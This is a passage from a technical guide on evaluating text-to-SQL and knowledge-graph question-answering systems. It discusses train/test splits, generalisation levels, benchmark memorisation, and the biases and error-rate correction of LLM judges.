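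|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising (university courses) | 21.7 | 80 | 0 | 70 | 2 |
| Restaurants | 16.4 | 95 | 0 | 100 | 11 |
| ATIS (flights) | 5.6 | 46 | 0 | 51 | 32 |
| Scholar (publications) | 4.2 | 52 | 0 | 59 | 6 |
| GeoQuery (US geography) | 3.6 | 57 | 0 | 71 | 40 |
| Academic (publications) | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 81 | 74 |

On Advising, the template filler beat every other system on the question split even though it cannot write new queries, so a score of 80 on that split is no evidence that a system can write them. The other systems could in principle write new queries but often didn't. On Advising's query split, 675 of the 705 answers from one of the better systems were queries found elsewhere in the dataset with only the names changed. Academic is the exception because it has almost as many distinct queries as questions, so its two splits are nearly the same.

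The choice of scorer matters more on a query split. For a familiar query, the model has learned which of several correct forms the dataset's makers prefer, but for a new one it has to guess. One GeoQuery question asks which of the states bordering Pennsylvania has the largest population. The reference sorts the states and keeps the top one, while a model found the maximum first and then selected the state that had it, which exact match rejected. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues had already standardised column order and table names, which would have prevented many rejections of correct queries, but some of the fall in scores on a query split may still come from the scorer.

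### Deciding what counts as new

The query split masks only values, such as names and numbers, so "lakes by area" and "rivers by length" count as different queries. This makes the split almost useless for WikiSQL, a large set of automatically generated questions. Its 80,654 questions have 77,840 distinct queries, yet more than half follow a single pattern, which selects one column where another has a given value. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) uses a stricter template split that also masks table and column names. A *database split*, which the survey *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (2022) describes, keeps whole databases out of the training set. It tests whether a model can work with unfamiliar tables, but the same query patterns can still appear in both the training and test sets.

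The notation used for the target outputs also affects which test examples count as new. When Finegan-Dollak and colleagues repeated their comparison on ATIS and GeoQuery with logical formulas instead of SQL, the query split made little difference. The formulas follow the wording of the question more closely. "What flights do you have from bwi to sfo" and "i need a reservation from bwi to sfo" share one SQL query but have two formulas, so a split by formula can put one in training and the other in the test. Equivalent questions can also have different SQL if annotators wrote their queries differently, as they had for 380 queries in ATIS, so questions should be grouped by meaning before they are split.

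### In-distribution questions, new combinations and unseen items

For knowledge graphs, Gu, Sadler and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond I.I.D*, defined three levels of generalisation. They look at the *schema items* in a query, which are its relations (such as "producer"), its classes (such as "theatre") and its functions (such as counting or "at least"). Names of individual people and things don't count. Let S_train be all the schema items in the training queries and S_q those in the query for a test question q. Suppose that the training set has questions about who produced a show, where it ran and how many seats a theatre has:

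| Level | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | S_q lies within S_train, and q comes from the same distribution as the training questions | Who produced some other show? |
| New combination | S_q lies within S_train, but no training query has this logical form | Which theatres with at least 10,000 seats have staged a show produced by Bob Boyett? |
| Unseen items | At least one item in S_q is missing from S_train | Who created a given television programme? |

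Gu and colleagues call the last level "zero-shot", but this differs from zero-shot prompting because the model has still trained on thousands of other questions from the benchmark.

Their own benchmark, GrailQA, has 64,331 questions over Freebase. Half the test questions come from subject areas that the training set leaves out, a quarter need new combinations and a quarter are in-distribution. They tested two kinds of model, one that writes a query and one that ranks a list of candidate queries. Each came in two versions, with BERT, a pretrained language model that represents words in context, or with GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed representation. These are the F1 scores:

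| Model | In-distribution | New combinations | Unseen items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a query, GloVe | 51.6 | 18.5 | 3.1 |
| Writes a query, BERT | 53.9 | 36.0 | 29.3 |
| Ranks candidates, GloVe | 67.3 | 47.8 | 33.8 |
| Ranks candidates, BERT | 67.0 | 53.9 | 55.7 |

BERT adds 22 to 26 points on unseen items, but someone with only the in-distribution scores would conclude that it hardly helps. Differences in convention are unlikely to explain the difference in BERT's benefit, because the same graduate students and crowd workers produced the questions for all three levels by the same procedure. The levels also aren't strictly ordered by difficulty. The best model did slightly better on unseen items than on new combinations, perhaps because a new combination usually needs a longer query.

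### Sorting and re-splitting existing datasets

*Knowledge Graph Question Answering Datasets and Their Generalizability* (Jiang and Usbeck, 2022) applies these levels to 25 datasets. Eleven had no usable queries or no valid split. Of the other 14, seven test only in-distribution questions, including SimpleQuestions, WebQuestionsSP and ComplexWebQuestions (a set of longer questions built automatically from WebQuestionsSP). Three also test new combinations, and four cover all three levels.

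Some of these labels are weaker than others. For WebQuestionsSP and ComplexWebQuestions, Jiang and Usbeck relied on the literature and did not check the questions. Gu and colleagues, who also class both as in-distribution, warn that such datasets probably contain a few unseen items. Where Jiang and Usbeck did measure, a dataset that covers all three levels may cover them very unevenly:

| Test set | In-distribution | New combinations | Unseen items |
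|---|---|---|---|
| QALD-9 | 30.7% | 35.3% | 34.0% |
| LC-QuAD | 43.4% | 55.9% | 0.7% |
| LC-QuAD 2.0 | 76.5% | 15.7% | 7.8% |

The 0.7% for LC-QuAD is seven questions. Their method compares only which items a query contains, not how the query arranges them, so a query that combines familiar items in a new way can be counted as in-distribution. It also ignores row limits, so it would treat queries for the four largest lakes and the ten largest lakes as the same.

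Jiang and Usbeck then re-split three datasets to include more of the harder questions. This takes almost no effort and keeps the original makers' conventions, but it changes the mix of questions. A lower overall score need not mean that a model did worse at any level, so scores have to be compared level by level. TeBaQA, a system that fills in learned templates, fell to an F1 of 0.0 on the re-split LC-QuAD. Jiang and Usbeck attribute this to features of the test questions having leaked into the original training set, but the result needs more caution than they give it. About a fifth of the new test questions are in-distribution, and a template system should still answer some of those, so a score of exactly zero could also come from a fault in the set-up.

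### Clusters and overlap

Splitting by cluster keeps near-duplicates together without anyone defining a template. For their query-log dataset, Walter and Bast used a language model to turn each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They averaged these lists over the questions for each query, compressed the results to 50 numbers and grouped the pairs that lay close together. Each pair with no close neighbours became its own cluster. They assigned 80% of the clusters to training and 10% each to validation and testing. The largest cluster in the current release has 165 pairs whose questions all ask which film has a given number in a film database. A random split would almost certainly have divided these pairs among the training, validation and test sets.

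A cluster split groups questions by topic. A question about a film director's birthplace and one about the source of a lake's main river may have the same query pattern but fall in different clusters, so the test set can contain patterns seen in training. The split makes the test harder than a random split does, but the test questions still come from the same source as the training questions.

For any split, the evaluator can measure the *pattern overlap*, the share of test questions whose query pattern also occurs in the training set. Walter and Bast used it to check whether their log-trained model had an unfair advantage on other people's benchmarks. They also confirmed that no training query appeared word for word in any test set. The logs' pattern overlap with each test set was never significantly higher than that of the benchmark's own training set, and was often much lower. The log-trained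 model's lead on QALD-7 and QALD-10 is therefore unlikely to come from training on more of the test patterns. Scoring the overlapping and non-overlapping questions separately also helps, because a model that scores 90 on familiar patterns and 20 on new ones still averages 83 if nine tenths of the test is familiar.

### New content and new conventions

All these splits use data from the original makers. A dataset from another source will reflect its own makers' conventions, although it seems more demanding and many researchers treat it as the real test of generalisation. If those makers kept ten rows for "the largest", a model that learned to keep four will lose marks on questions it interprets correctly. Such a difference may partly explain the log-trained model's low score on SimpleQuestions.

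The two changes can be separated with four tests:

| | Same conventions | New conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Same content | A random split. Tests whether the model matches this dataset. | The same kind of questions, with reference answers by other makers. Tests how far the score depends on the first makers' choices. |
| New content | A split by query, level or cluster. Tests whether the model can handle new content when it knows what form of answer to give. | A dataset from another source. Tests both at once. |

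Suppose a model trained on the lake benchmark scores 0.90 on the random split and 0.57 on another team's questions about rivers. Those two scores don't show how much of the 33-point fall comes from new content and how much from new conventions. Suppose the model also scores 0.80 on river questions by the original makers, and 0.65 on the original test questions after the other team has written new references for them. New content alone lowers the score by 10 points and new conventions alone lower it by 25, so most of the fall comes from format mismatch and similar losses. If the 0.80 and 0.65 were swapped, most of it would be a failure to generalise. The two drops won't always add up so closely to the total, because a new topic can force choices that never came up before, such as whether a river's length includes the part abroad.

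Evaluators most often lack the test with new references, though it takes little work to create. A second team can write queries for a hundred existing test questions without seeing the original queries. Jin and Zhu's corrected BIRD questions come close to this, but Jin and Zhu were repairing errors, not choosing between acceptable answers. If a second team isn't available, the evaluator can state the new dataset's conventions in the prompt and measure how much of the drop in score disappears, with the reservations that apply to any such prompt.

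### A fine-tuned system and an untrained one

Walter and Bast's comparison of their two systems shows how hard it is to read a result when several things differ. GRISP is the fine-tuned system with 7 billion parameters, here trained on each benchmark's own training set. GRASP explores the graph with no training examples. The last column comes from a separate test in which GRASP ran on a 7-billion-parameter model from the same Qwen2.5 family that GRISP uses:

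| Benchmark | Training pairs | GRISP | GRASP with GPT-4.1 | GRASP with Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComplexWebQuestions | 27,639 | 77.0 | 44.5 | not tested |
| WebQuestionsSP | 3,453 | 73.3 | 52.3 | 24.1 |
| WikiWebQuestions | 2,431 | 78.8 | 75.3 | 37.0 |
| QALD-10 | 412 | 44.5 | 72.7 | 39.3 |
| QALD-7 | 100 | 46.7 | 79.8 | not tested |

GRISP leads by 33 and 21 points on the two Freebase benchmarks and trails by 28 and 33 on the two QALD sets. Walter and Bast say that GRISP wins where a model can learn the query patterns from enough training data. This is more careful than concluding that fine-tuning taught GRISP the conventions of the Freebase benchmarks and that it fails wherever it has to generalise.

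Model size explains much of the reversal. With models of the same size, GRISP also leads on QALD-10, by 5 points, so its deficit against GPT-4.1 there doesn't show that fine-tuning hurt it. Its lead is much larger on WebQuestionsSP (49 points) and WikiWebQuestions (42 points). The knowledge graph can't explain this difference, because WikiWebQuestions uses the same one as QALD-10. Nor would it be explained by the 7-billion-parameter model being bad at operating GRASP's search tools, which may be true but would handicap it on every benchmark. Training data therefore seems to help far more when the test set resembles it. The amount of data could also explain the difference, because WikiWebQuestions has six times as many training pairs as QALD-10. Training GRISP on only 412 pairs from WikiWebQuestions, the number in QALD-10's training set, would show whether resemblance or amount matters more.

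GRASP's tools also let it run a query, check the result and revise repeatedly, while GRISP stops at the first query that returns anything. In the earlier Walter and Bast study, letting GPT-4.1 criticise and revise its own final query raised GRASP's score on ComplexWebQuestions from 44.2 to 58.5 without any training examples. So perhaps 14 of the 33 points on that benchmark have little to do with conventions. Three similar training examples raised the score of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini from 23.5 to 63.7, which suggests that a training set can quickly supply most of what is missing, though some of what it supplies may not be convention.

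### What a near-zero score before training can show

Researchers sometimes use a model's score before fine-tuning to argue that fine-tuning created an ability. In *GLARE*, Vasu and Mangannavar (2026) built a system that answers questions about an image classifier, such as how often a bed and a wall both mattered when it recognised a bedroom. A language model turns the question into SQL and runs it on a database of explanations. They fine-tuned six open models on 50,000 question-query pairs generated from 24 templates and tested them on 500 new pairs from the same templates. With the same prompt, Gemma 2 9B got the right result on 0.2% of the test pairs before fine-tuning and 95.2% after. They conclude that the ability came from fine-tuning "rather than pre-existing SQL knowledge or in-context learning".

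The scores don't support this, because the SQL could not be judged in almost any of the untrained model's outputs. The scorer reads the text between two markers. Gemma 2 9B wrote the markers every time, but the text between them was valid SQL in only 3.2% of cases. For the 27-billion-parameter version, the figure was 0.6%. A model of that size can very likely write valid queries more often than that. Formatting symbols around the code, or a sentence of explanation, would produce the same figures, and reading a few dozen outputs would show whether they did.

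Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 14B produced 78 valid SQL queries, of which 22 (28%) gave the right result. The 7B version produced 189 valid queries, of which 16 (8%) were correct. The models evidently already had some ability, but invalid SQL can't explain all of the smaller model's failures. Its valid queries that gave wrong results could reflect real errors or unstated choices, such as whether to give a share as 0.4 or 40.

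One control would settle most of this. It would give the untrained Gemma a few solved examples from templates other than the question's, strip any text around the query Gemma writes, and run the query. The examples would show the tables and the required form without providing an answer to copy. If Gemma then scored 70%, most of the ability would have been there before training. If it stayed near zero, Vasu and Mangannavar would be right.

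The 95.2% is an in-distribution score, and hand-written text patterns with no learning reached 74.4% on the same test, much as the template filler did on Advising. In three further tests with changed content, the fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B scored 89.6% on a database with different object names, 45.1% on unfamiliar phrasings and 19.5% on questions that need kinds of SQL absent from the 24 templates. Vasu and Mangannavar call the result with new names their strongest evidence of generalisation, but that test used the same templates and tables, and new names don't count as new items under Gu and colleagues' definition.

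The 19.5% score may not reflect a limit of the model either. Many of those questions need standard SQL features, such as ranking rows within groups, which were probably in the model's original training data. After fine-tuning, the model answered them with the closest of the 24 templates, and 99% of its queries on this test ran without an error. Fine-tuning may have taught it to use those templates whatever the question. Running the model from before fine-tuning on the same 118 questions, with the same kind of examples, would show whether fine-tuning had made it worse at answering them.

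### Memorised benchmarks

Every comparison between a trained and an untrained model assumes that the untrained one has not seen the benchmark. This is often doubtful for models trained on much of the public web. A model that has memorised test questions, or just many examples from the same source, has learned some of the benchmark's conventions. Its score will be too high, and a fine-tuned model's advantage over it will look too small. If its score then falls on a new dataset, the inflated earlier score can make the fall look like failed generalisation or the effect of new conventions.

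Gashkov, Perevalov and colleagues (2025), in *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs*, tried to measure this with 11 open models. For a question such as "Who developed Skype?", one prompt supplied the Wikidata identifiers that the query needs, Q40984 for Skype and P178 for "developer". A second prompt replaced them with random numbers and did not mention Wikidata. A model that only assembles a query from the parts it receives should do equally well with both. On QALD-9-plus, a version of a popular benchmark, Mistral-Large's share of correct answers fell from 61% with the first prompt to 46% with the second. Some queries contained real Wikidata identifiers that the second prompt had not supplied, so the models were drawing on memory of Wikidata.

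However, memory of a knowledge graph is different from memory of a benchmark, and Gashkov and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they attribute the difference between two benchmarks to memorisation. With real identifiers, the best score was 61% on QALD-9-plus but only 15% on MCWQ, which is rarely used. Rewording the MCWQ questions in better English brought no real improvement, so clumsy wording is an unlikely cause. But many MCWQ questions also impose several conditions at once, and this complexity, which rewording doesn't remove, could also explain the low score.

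The effect of masking also suggests that memorisation doesn't explain the scores. If models had memorised the popular benchmark, QALD-9-plus, masking should reduce their scores most there. Instead, Qwen2.5 72B's correct answers fell from 257 to 229 of 460 on QALD-9-plus and from 24 to 2 of 155 on MCWQ. However, the masked prompt also removed the prefixes that distinguish items from properties, which may affect long queries more than short ones.

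The same uncertainty affects GRASP's lead on the QALD sets, which were public before GPT-4.1 came out. But WebQuestionsSP had been public since 2016, and GPT-4.1 scored only 52.3 on it, so a model can evidently fail to learn a benchmark's conventions well even when the benchmark is available online.

Fresh questions from the same makers would be a better test than a rarely used dataset. Gashkov and colleagues mention an earlier system, SPARQLGEN, that did very well on QALD-9 and much worse on the newly released QALD-10. The drop looks like memorisation, but QALD-9 was also written for a different knowledge graph, DBpedia, which could explain some of it. For the lake benchmark, the original makers could write another 200 questions about the same database, following the same conventions, after the model's training cutoff. If the model scores 0.75 on the old questions and 0.60 on the new ones,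 neither the topic nor the four-row rule can explain the difference.

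## Judging correctness with people or language models

Any equivalence test will reject a query for the ten largest lakes if the reference query returns four, although a user might be happy with either. Somebody has to read the question and decide whether the answer is acceptable. Human review is slow and expensive, so evaluators often use an *LLM judge*, a language model that decides whether an answer is correct or which of two answers is better. An LLM judge also makes false rejections and false acceptances, so the evaluator has to measure these errors against human verdicts before using the judge to show that a benchmark's original scorer was wrong.

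### Choosing what to ask and what to show

An early paper on the method, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), describes judges that compare two answers and judges that score a single answer. Comparing every pair of models requires many judgements when there are many models, because the number of pairs grows quadratically. Single scores are more likely than comparisons to shift when the evaluator changes the judge model.

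A preference between two answers can't identify a false rejection, because it doesn't show that either answer is correct. If one query sorts the lakes by depth and another sorts them by name, a judge may sensibly prefer the depth query even though both are wrong. In the Wikidata comparison, the judge preferred the log-trained model on 72% of the SPINACH questions, although that model's F1 on SPINACH was only 29. To count correct answers, an evaluator needs a separate verdict on each answer.

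The evaluator also has to decide what the judge will see:

| Design | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Preference between two answers | Which answer the judge finds better | Both may be wrong |
| Verdict without the reference | Whether the judge believes the answer | The judge may not know the right answer |
| Verdict with the reference | Whether the answer agrees with the reference | The reference may be wrong or follow an unstated convention |
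| Verdict with execution results | Whether the query and its rows look right | Wrong logic can return the right rows |
| Human verdict | Whether a competent reader accepts the answer | Slow, and readers may disagree |

A judge will probably reject the ten-lake query if given the reference and accept it otherwise. Execution results help the judge notice an empty table or a reservoir among the lakes, but they can also make a bad query look good, as when a wrong age condition happens to exclude nobody. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes between judges that work from fixed information and judges that carry out checks themselves. A judge that could run its own tests on database queries might catch the wrong age condition.

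### Answer matching

Comparing an answer with a known correct one is usually easier than checking it from scratch. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested a method based on this, called *answer matching*, in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. A model answers a question without seeing any options. A second model, the matcher, then reads the question, the answer and the reference answer, and judges whether the two answers mean the same thing.

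They began with the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, where a rule-based program can check the answers. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which allows for chance much as kappa does but estimates it from both raters' verdicts pooled together. These are the results for answers by Qwen2.5-7B:

| Method | Agreement with the rule-based check (π) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 as matcher | 0.98 |
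| Qwen3 1.7B as matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 as judge, without the reference | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, one option at a time | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

A tiny model with the reference did much better than a very large one without it. Under ordinary multiple choice, 85% of the errors were false acceptances, where the model picked the right option but couldn't produce the answer unaided.

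For answers in words, Chandak and colleagues had people grade 800 responses by four models to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA. The graders compared each response with the reference answer and used web searches and calculators. Of the language models given the reference, the better ones agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other. Models that judged without the reference did worse. When judging this way, DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini made over 80% of their errors by accepting wrong answers.

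The agreement between human graders and matchers is strong evidence for answer matching on questions with a single right answer, but much weaker evidence that matching handles unstated conventions. The agreement figures cover only the 493 MMLU-Pro and 126 GPQA questions that both graders considered specific enough and that had a unique answer. This filter removed more than half the questions, often because they relied on the options to show what kind of answer was wanted. Unstated conventions would do the most harm on those questions. The human graders also worked from the reference answers, so their agreement with the matchers doesn't show that the references were right.

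The matcher will accept the ten-lake query only if the evaluator gives it several acceptable answers or a rule about what may vary. Chandak and colleagues recommend listing several reference answers when a question has more than one. They did not test whether a matcher would wrongly accept a vague answer or a list of guesses from a model.

The matcher needn't be a large language model. *BERT-as-a-Judge* reports that a small model trained for matching did as well as much larger judges. Across the study's 36 models and 15 tasks, scores based on comparing text correlated poorly with human judgments.

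### Questions the judge can't answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, studied how a judge's own knowledge affects its verdicts. Financial professionals wrote 160 difficult questions with full answers, and the team added 40 questions from MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks. Experts then graded 1,200 responses from six models. Five of those models also served as judges, so the team knew which questions each judge had answered correctly itself. These are GPT-4o's kappas with the experts when it graded one response at a time:

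| GPT-4o's own answer to the question | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Expert's answer as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Incorrect | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

Without a correct reference, GPT-4o was close to useless at grading responses to questions it had got wrong itself. It agreed very well with the experts once it had the expert's answer, so the difficulty of grading those responses can't explain the failure. Qwen2.5 7B, a far smaller model, agreed with the experts better when given their references than GPT-4o did without them.

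The reference has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' overall kappa was 0.69 with expert references and 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had verified. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that the team had deliberately made wrong. References used in practice also contain mistakes. GPT-4 wrote the 40 MT-Bench references, and 15 of them had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

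All these judges are now old, and current models could answer many more of the questions. But evaluators most want help with questions that are hard for the newest models, and a new judge will have the same problem with those. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove an extreme case in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. Suppose a judge grades answers to yes/no questions by comparing them with its own, and every model it grades is right wherever the judge is right. A better model gets more of the judge's wrong answers right, so it disagrees with the judge more often. The judge therefore ranks the models in the reverse of their true order.

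Judges that lack the correct answer seem more likely to accept a fluent wrong answer than to reject a good one. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges without reference answers and found that their ratings clustered near the top of the scale, because most responses look strong when read alone. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges accepted their own incorrect answers more often than those of other models. An evaluator who uses such a judge to find correct answers that were marked wrong will tend to overcount them.

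### Wrong references and stubborn judges

A judge given a wrong reference may follow it or overrule it. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) examined judges that check the values a model passes to software tools. When the researchers replaced the correct value in the reference with a wrong one, the judges' acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 points on two benchmarks.

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite behaviour on factual questions. The study replaced the reference answers with other names or terms and counted a verdict as accurate if it followed the new reference. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, largely because it rejected answers that matched the new reference but contradicted the model's prior knowledge. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

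The two results probably differ because a judge can remember a scientific fact but has to work out a tool value from the record of a task. Overruling the reference helps an evaluator who wants to find correct answers that a faulty reference rejected, but it misleads one who wants to know how many answers follow the benchmark's convention, since a judge may accept the ten-lake query even when instructed to require four.

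### Order, length and shared errors

Many language-model judges favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and showed them each pair of answers in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose the first position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate differed from that by 0.2 percentage points, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's differed by 12.5 and Qwen3 8B's by 19.2. Flash and Qwen3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts each time they saw the same prompt, so repeating the prompt wouldn't have revealed the bias.

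A judge that does well on one task can do badly on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was off by only 4.1 points on MT-Bench, but in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used pairs of summaries, its verdict depended on the order of the summaries in 908 comparisons. It chose the second position in both orders in 794 of these and the first position in both orders in one. GPT-4o mini picked the same position in both orders for 78.7% of the pairs in one test of long texts, according to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026). In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared responses containing advertisements, and swapping the order produced inconsistent verdicts 31% of the time on average and 24% of the time for the best judge.

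Answer length seems to affect verdicts less than it used to. Earlier studies reported large effects, but Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for every judge. That is surprisingly low, since fuller answers are often better. The result comes from a single set of instructions, so evaluators should still check for a length effect when their two models write at very different lengths.

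Their results also show that how well a judge does on preference tasks is a poor guide to how well it judges correctness. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, which uses human preference labels, but 20th on JudgeBench, which uses labels for objective correctness. Raw agreement can also mislead, as one judge with about 85% agreement on MT-Bench had a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance agreement doesn't explain the whole gap, because 85% agreement on two equally common verdicts gives a kappa of 0.70. The raw figure also excludes pairs that people called ties, while the kappa apparently includes them.

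Using several judges helps less than expected because they make many of the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 wrong verdicts by a version of Jev on health questions. Three language models gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. The middle verdict of the three was no more accurate than the best single judge on any dataset. That comparison favours the single judge, since the researchers picked it after seeing the results, but a panel still can't replace human labels.

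### Correcting for the judge's error rates

*Sensitivity* is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and *specificity* is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. In the terms used above, sensitivity is 1 − r and specificity is 1 − a. If the evaluator knows both, the equation for a score can be solved for the share of answers that are really correct:

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

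Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It requires sensitivity and specificity to add up to more than 1, which any judge better than guessing will satisfy. Suppose that two judges each accept 70% of a model's answers:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.92 | 0.95 |
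| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Calculation | 0.50 / 0.72 | 0.30 / 0.55 |
| Corrected rate | 69% | 55% |

Judge A's raw figure is almost right only because its errors nearly cancel. It wrongly rejects about 5.6% of all answers and wrongly accepts about 6.1%. Judge B wrongly rejects 2.7% and wrongly accepts 18.2%, so its raw figure is 15 points too high.

To estimate the two rates, people label a random sample of the model's answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. Sensitivity is the share of human-accepted answers that the judge also accepts, and specificity is the share of human-rejected answers that it also rejects. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about statutes, the judge and the human graders both accepted 61.2% of GPT-4o's answers and both rejected 27.1%. The judge rejected another 10.8% that the graders accepted, and accepted 0.9% that they rejected. Its sensitivity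 was therefore 61.2/72.0, or 0.85, and its specificity was 27.1/28.0, or 0.97. The judge and the graders agreed on 88% of the answers, yet GPT-4o's accuracy was 62% by the judge's verdicts and 72% by the graders'.

If the sample instead contains fixed numbers of accepted and rejected answers, as in the earlier audit of 100 passes and 100 failures, the evaluator first has to weight each group by its share of all the answers.

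### Separate error rates for each model

The statute judge often rejected answers that were factually right but not specific enough. It would reject fewer correct answers from a model that writes more specific ones, so its error rates on GPT-4o's answers wouldn't apply to that model. If the judge accepted 90% of that model's answers, the formula with the GPT-4o rates would give 0.868/0.818, or 106%. An evaluator would notice that this is impossible, but most error rates taken from another model would give a wrong figure that looks plausible.

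Even a judge that agrees with people on most answers can rank models wrongly. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with people on a share *g* of the answers can be wrong about a model's score by as much as 1 − *g* in either direction. With 88% agreement, it could overrate one model by 12 points and underrate another by 12, so agreement alone would guarantee the ranking only if the models were more than 24 points apart. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so agreement would have to exceed 99% for each model to guarantee their ranking.

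Error rates can also differ between kinds of answer. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026), Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri found that scores from judges without special training correlated with the reference scores at an average of 0.60 in English but 0.47 in Spanish. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest estimating the rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, then combining the corrected results, though each extra group needs its own human labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a different estimator that also allows the judge's reliability to vary across answers.

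### How uncertainty carries over

The corrected rate is uncertain because the evaluator estimates three quantities from samples. Let p be the judged rate on n answers and θ the corrected rate. Let q₁ be the sensitivity, estimated from m₁ human-accepted answers, and q₀ the specificity, estimated from m₀ human-rejected answers. The variance of θ is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀] / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)².

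A larger n reduces only the first term. The denominator shrinks as the judge gets worse, which magnifies all three.

Suppose that judges A and B each assessed 1,000 answers, and that people had accepted 100 of the labelled answers and rejected 100. With the small-sample adjustments that Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend, the 95% range is 62% to 77% for judge A and 44% to 65% for judge B. Using human labels on 200 randomly chosen answers, without either judge, would have been more precise, with a range of 6 or 7 points either side of the estimate.

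The same problem arises more generally. Lee, Zeng and colleagues work out when the correction does better than human labels alone, assuming large samples and a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity. Both must exceed about 85%, and even at 90% the correction helps only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%.

They also tried the method on human votes from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two models' responses. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and a tenth of the votes used to estimate its error rates, the correction brought the average bias in six models' win rates close to zero. The 95% ranges covered the true win rates at least 95% of the time, but at 18 to 27 points across, they were too wide to distinguish models of similar quality.

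### How much human labelling a judge can save

*Prediction-powered inference* makes better use of the same labels. The evaluator takes the judge's acceptance rate on the unlabelled answers and adds the average difference between the human and judge verdicts on the labelled ones. The evaluator then averages this corrected rate with the estimate from the human labels alone, giving the corrected rate more weight when the judge is more reliable. With the best weight, the combined estimate is at least as precise as the one from the human labels alone.

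Dorner and colleagues prove that for yes/no verdicts and randomly chosen labels, no other unbiased method of this general kind can do better. However many answers the judge assesses, it can multiply the value of the human labels by at most

1/(1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between human and judge verdicts. For judge A, ρ² is 0.52, so 200 labels could be worth about 420. For judge B, it is 0.36, and the same labels could be worth about 310.

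Their main result applies when a new model is at least as good as the judge, meaning that the judge's verdicts are correct no more often than the model's answers. If the verdicts are also correct at least half the time, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, and the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed, for example from 1,000 to 500. In tests of yes/no verdicts on MMLU and MT-Bench, the saving exceeded this limit only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

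The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering, as matching an answer to a correct reference often is. If a matcher had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.98 and the evaluated model was right half the time, ρ² would be 0.92 and each label could be worth about 13 labels used without the matcher. The best way to reduce labelling may therefore be to make sure the references are correct.

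Prediction-powered inference needs labels for a random sample of the answers being tested. The error-rate formula can use a labelled sample with a different share of correct answers, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both sets. An older labelled set of the same model's answers is therefore suitable, but new labels are needed when the model changes.

### What a judged rate can support

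An evaluator can estimate how many false rejections the original scorer made by applying the judge to the answers it rejected. In the lake example, the scorer rejected 51% of the untrained model's answers, including correct answers that made up 32% of all its answers. An accurate judge should therefore accept about 63% of the rejected answers.

The count is much less reliable when false rejections are rare. If only 5% of the rejected answers were correct, judge A would accept about 24% of the rejected answers, and about four in five of those acceptances would be wrong. The evaluator should estimate the judge's error rates on rejected answers, since these probably include more near misses than the answers that passed. People should also confirm some of the supposed false rejections before anyone reports that false rejections exist.

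A corrected rate still describes only the questions in the test. If they came from the same source as the training set, even perfect verdicts wouldn't show that the model generalises to other sources. They also wouldn't show that the model would follow a convention if required to. A list of ten lakes may be a good answer to the question as written but useless for a form with four lines. The evaluator can find out whether the model would keep to four only by stating the limit and running it again.

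Judging answers for correctness also can't establish what users would want from an ambiguous question. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluators usually combine several human ratings into one correct label, although the grading criteria may have more than one valid interpretation. In the *No Free Labels* study, all three experts gave the same definite verdict on only 54% of the responses. The team excluded the 14% with no consensus or a consensus of "not sure", so its agreement figures don't cover the least clear cases.

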